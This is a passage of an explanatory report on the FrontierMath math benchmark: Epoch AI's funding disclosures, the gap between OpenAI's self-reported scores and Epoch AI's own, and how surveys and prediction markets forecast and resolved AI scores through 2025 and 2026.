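In the clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to make this information public. It has since disclosed much more. Its pages for v1 and v2 say that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and they link to a conflict-of-interest statement. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published the results whatever they were. Epoch AI has also disclosed a further conflict of interest by listing OpenAI as a partner in a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, presumably the review that led to v2.

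The 20 fully withheld problems in Tier 4 partly answer Romer's objection, since OpenAI cannot hire anyone to solve a problem it has not read. But Glazer wrote in early 2025 that secrecy made progress on FrontierMath harder for the public to interpret, and wondered whether it was worth the trouble.

Epoch AI took a different approach with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Anyone can read the problems, and there are no solutions to leak. Epoch AI withholds only the verifiers, the programs that check a proposed answer. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for the pilot, and Epoch AI promised to sell access to the verifiers on the same terms to every buyer, and never exclusively. Epoch AI states in *About FrontierMath* that it alone owns the new benchmark. At the full launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the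 only company that had bought access, so it still had a tool its competitors lacked, though they could now buy it too.

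## What the scores did to forecasts

When OpenAI announced its 25% score, several hundred people were taking part in a survey about how well AI would do on FrontierMath a year later. AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before they had heard of o3 and others afterwards. Traders on prediction markets bet on similar questions through 2025. Many started from OpenAI's scores, but Epoch AI's lower scores decided some of the outcomes.

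### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. According to Epoch AI's later review, 73% had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of the public. For FrontierMath, 353 respondents forecast the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025.

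A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, gives the full rules. A system could use tools and scaffolds but could not have an unfair advantage over a human. Pass@k did not count, because mathematicians have to settle on one answer. The computing also had to cost no more than paying a person to do the same work equally well. For a software benchmark in the same survey, Binksmith and colleagues refused to count pre-release o3's 71.7% because the model had made five attempts at each task.

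The cost rule made it hard to say what the best score was at the start, since OpenAI had not published what its FrontierMath run cost. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who decided how the survey questions resolved, worked out an estimate in the comments on the Manifold page. Lifland took the two shades of OpenAI's bar as 8% and 25%, and guessed from OpenAI's spending on ARC-AGI that these had cost $7 and $1,200 per problem. For a human, the guesses were $200 per problem to reach 8% and $1,000 to reach 25%. If costs rise exponentially between the two scores, the AI becomes as expensive as the human at a fraction x of the way from 8% to 25%, where

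x = log(200/7) / [log(1200/7) − log(1000/200)] ≈ 0.95

8% + 0.95 × 17% ≈ 24%

An earlier attempt, using guessed costs of $20 and $10,000 for the AI, had given about 16%. AI Digest listed o3 at 24% with an asterisk for "unconfirmed". The starting figure therefore depended heavily on guesses about cost, although it happened to be close to OpenAI's 25.2%.

### How two errors produced an accurate median

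The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%. Epoch AI put the actual figure at 40.7%, or 118 of the 290 private problems. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 132 valid intervals, 76.5% contained it.

The combined median mixes two very different sets of forecasts. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before o3's announcement was "around 30%" below the 40.7% result, and the median made afterward was about 10% too high. These differences must be in percentage points, which puts the early median at about 11% and the later one at about 51%. If the 30% were relative, the early median would be 28.5%, but Binksmith and colleagues note that it was below o3's score of 24%.

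The combined median came out right because of how many people answered before and after o3. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives totals for the whole survey of 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after. If the 353 people who answered on FrontierMath split in the same proportion, about 118 answered early and 235 late. The median is then the 177th lowest forecast. If all 118 early forecasts were below 40%, another 59 of the late ones, or a quarter, would have to be below it too. The combined median would therefore be roughly the lower quartile of the late forecasts. AI Digest would have reported a median of about 11% if it had closed the survey on 19 December, and about 51% if it had opened the survey a day or two after that date.

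The intervals probably mix the two groups in the same way. A range centred near 11% has to be very wide to include 40.7%, so many of the 31 misses presumably came from people who answered early. All 132 intervals concern a single outcome, so the 76.5% is weak evidence of how well these people judge their own uncertainty in general.

After the announcement, the typical forecast error fell from about 30 points to about 10. Despite the doubts about OpenAI's score, people who took it into account made better forecasts than people who knew only the earlier 2% score.

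### Why the later forecasts were too high

People who answered after the announcement started from OpenAI's figure, but AI Digest resolved the question using Epoch AI's, a mismatch that Epoch AI acknowledges. These forecasters expected the score to rise about 27 points, from 24% to 51%, and their final figure was 10 points too high. The actual rise was 22 points from Epoch AI's highest score for o3, 18.7%. By that measure, about half of the error came from the different starting point, and the rest came from too much optimism about the year ahead. But the rise was almost 31 points from the 10% that Epoch AI reported in April, more than they had expected.

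The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review was also too optimistic. In May 2025, a few weeks after Epoch AI published the 10% result, they expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. In the review, they argue that even 75% was not an unreasonable forecast. If undergraduate and graduate problems make up about three quarters of the benchmark, a model that could solve most of them might score close to 75%. Simulations of benchmark progress also pointed to high scores, though they were based on little data.

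The argument from difficulty was fragile even on its own terms. In Epoch AI's other published breakdown, only 60% of the problems are at those two levels. The researcher also concedes that the tiers do not cleanly separate what models can and cannot solve, partly because a model can sometimes "cheese" a problem, reaching the answer by an informal argument that would not pass as a proof. The researcher also admits to having revised their views too much because of o3.

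Errors in the benchmark also made a 75% score harder to reach, though forecasters could not have known how many there were. Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1-3 turned out to be sound. A 75% score required credit on 225 problems, so a model would have had to earn points on at least 53 faulty ones.

### Bets on o3's score at release

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write, and the prices work as probabilities. One question was *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* The creator would settle the question by the highest score that OpenAI claimed after releasing the model, or by personal judgement if OpenAI claimed none within two weeks. The creator excluded the December score of 25.2% because OpenAI might improve the model before release.

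At some point between the launches of o3-mini and o3, traders put only a 6% chance on o3 scoring below 30%, and a 16% chance on it scoring at least 50%. This made sense at the time, because OpenAI had just reported 32% for o3-mini and the full model ought to beat the small one. Few traders seem to have considered that OpenAI might sell a cheaper version of o3 than the one it had shown.

OpenAI then released o3 without a FrontierMath score. The market's creator waited the two weeks and was reluctant to rely on Epoch AI's 10%, because Epoch AI's scores were well below OpenAI's. But there was no sign that o3 had improved much since December, so "less than 30%" seemed fair, and Manifold shows that the market settled there on 14 May 2025. OpenAI's own score of 15.8%, published in August, was also below 30%, so the traders had been wrong by either organisation's measure.

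### Bets on the held-out problems

Another market, Manifold's *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset*, covered the problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. It stood at 72% in February 2025 and 59% in March. It would resolve YES if o3 scored within 5 points of 25%, and NO if o3 scored outside that range, OpenAI refused, or the test was not completed in time. The creator had set the deadline at 31 December 2024, which traders assumed was a typo for 2025.

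The market's 72% was too high even if OpenAI's score was honest and the company cooperated. The held-out set has 50 problems, so YES meant solving between 10 and 15 of them. A model with exactly a 25% chance on each problem would do that only 67% of the time. It was also possible that nobody would run the test, or that the two sets would differ in difficulty, which one trader in the Manifold comments considered likely. Because the market could easily resolve NO without any cheating, its price was a poor measure of whether people trusted OpenAI.

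Epoch AI apparently published no score for o3 on held-out problems, so under its rules the forecasting question should have resolved NO at the end of 2025. That resolution would not show whether access to the solutions had helped the model.

### Whose score counts

A forecasting question usually names a resolution source, the publication that decides its outcome. For FrontierMath in 2025, the choice of source could matter as much as the models' performance. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any credible report, including a blog post. Its creator settled it as YES on 31 January 2025, based on OpenAI's 32% score for o3-mini. A similar Manifold market, *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, settled as YES on 20 February after a trader pointed to the same score.

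By Epoch AI's measurements, no model had reached that level yet. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the best single run at 29% in October 2025. A question tied to Epoch AI's leaderboard would also have resolved YES, but more than eight months later. One trader in the February market noticed that OpenAI reported 5.8% for its older model o1-mini in a single attempt, while Epoch AI's original paper had put every model below 2%. The trader wondered whether the two organisations were testing consistently, two months before Epoch AI's test of o3 made that question news.

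The Manifold market that copied AI Digest's question was the hardest to settle, because it would resolve based on AI Digest, which had not said whether it would use companies' own scores. Two traders, bens and Bayesian, argued about this at length in the comments. bens said that a score is meaningful only when every model takes the same test, and compared OpenAI's 32% to taking the SAT with unlimited time and ten tries. Bayesian replied that running a model many times and combining the answers is legitimate as long as nobody consults the answer key, and that the question was about AI systems rather than bare models.

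Bayesian's reading of the rules was better, since they allowed scaffolds and ruled out only pass@k and excessive cost. But OpenAI had not published what its o3-mini run cost, so it was unclear whether the run met the cost limit. AI Digest ended up using Epoch AI's scores, which were easier to work with because Epoch AI tested many models under documented conditions.

Prices on the AI Digest question swung widely over the year. When the original ranges no longer suited the market, Manifold opened new versions with finer ranges. One version, with 14 traders, closed at its current odds on 12 February 2025, while a larger one continued through the autumn.

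| Best score by the end of 2025 | Odds in February 2025 | Odds in late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% (the actual result) | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

In February, soon after OpenAI's 32% score, traders' forecasts were far too high. By late October they were too low, with most of the money on a score below 35%. Forecasts on Metaculus, which combines users' predictions without betting, also peaked early. Its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters in early 2025 and a later estimate of 42.4%, within two points of the result.

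Part of the late rise may have come from a change in the test, since Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold only weeks before the year-end score. Even if a forecast names a single tester in advance, changes in that tester's method can still affect the result.

Scores from repeated attempts caused further confusion. In Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, a trader cited 49% for an OpenAI agent "with 16 tries", which sounds like pass@16. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* listed a recent result of 49%, presumably the same one, as a reason to expect a high score, without mentioning the tries. In October, Epoch AI had found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all its runs of all models. A trader took this as a sign that a single model could score 70%.

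The Metaculus question on 85% and Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* both resolved as No. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), which had a deadline of 15 May 2025, also resolved as No. Forecasters had given it an 18% chance. These questions would have resolved the same way with either OpenAI's scores or Epoch AI's, because neither organisation had reported a single-attempt score near their thresholds.

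### Where the scores went

FrontierMath scores rose quickly both before and after Epoch AI's April 2025 test of o3. On Epoch AI's own tests, the best score went from 2% in November 2024 to between 15% and 19% in April 2025, counting o4-mini, then to 29% in October and 40.7% at the end of the year. o3's score of 10% was low compared with OpenAI's claim, but five times the best score from five months earlier.

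Scores rose much further in 2026. When Epoch AI released v2 on 12 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The rise from 40.7% to 87% exaggerates the progress of those six months, because Epoch AI had repaired many problems in between. The same rough adjustment used for o3's scores turns 40.7% on v1 into at most about 71% of the problems without errors. This suggests that forecasts of 60% or 70% for 2025 were closer to the models' actual ability than to their reported scores.

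In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model scored 98% on Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that set as saturated, meaning that models have almost no room left to improve on it. Mathematicians were also using AI far more in their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

The 98% is again a company's own score, so forecasters still need to know whose scores will count. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the 2026 survey contains no rule about self-reported scores. In 2025 Lifland was responsible for deciding which scores counted, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

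Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, addresses one source of the trouble by setting a fixed budget, so a developer cannot raise its score simply by spending more on each problem. An AI system has to prove or disprove the statements of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
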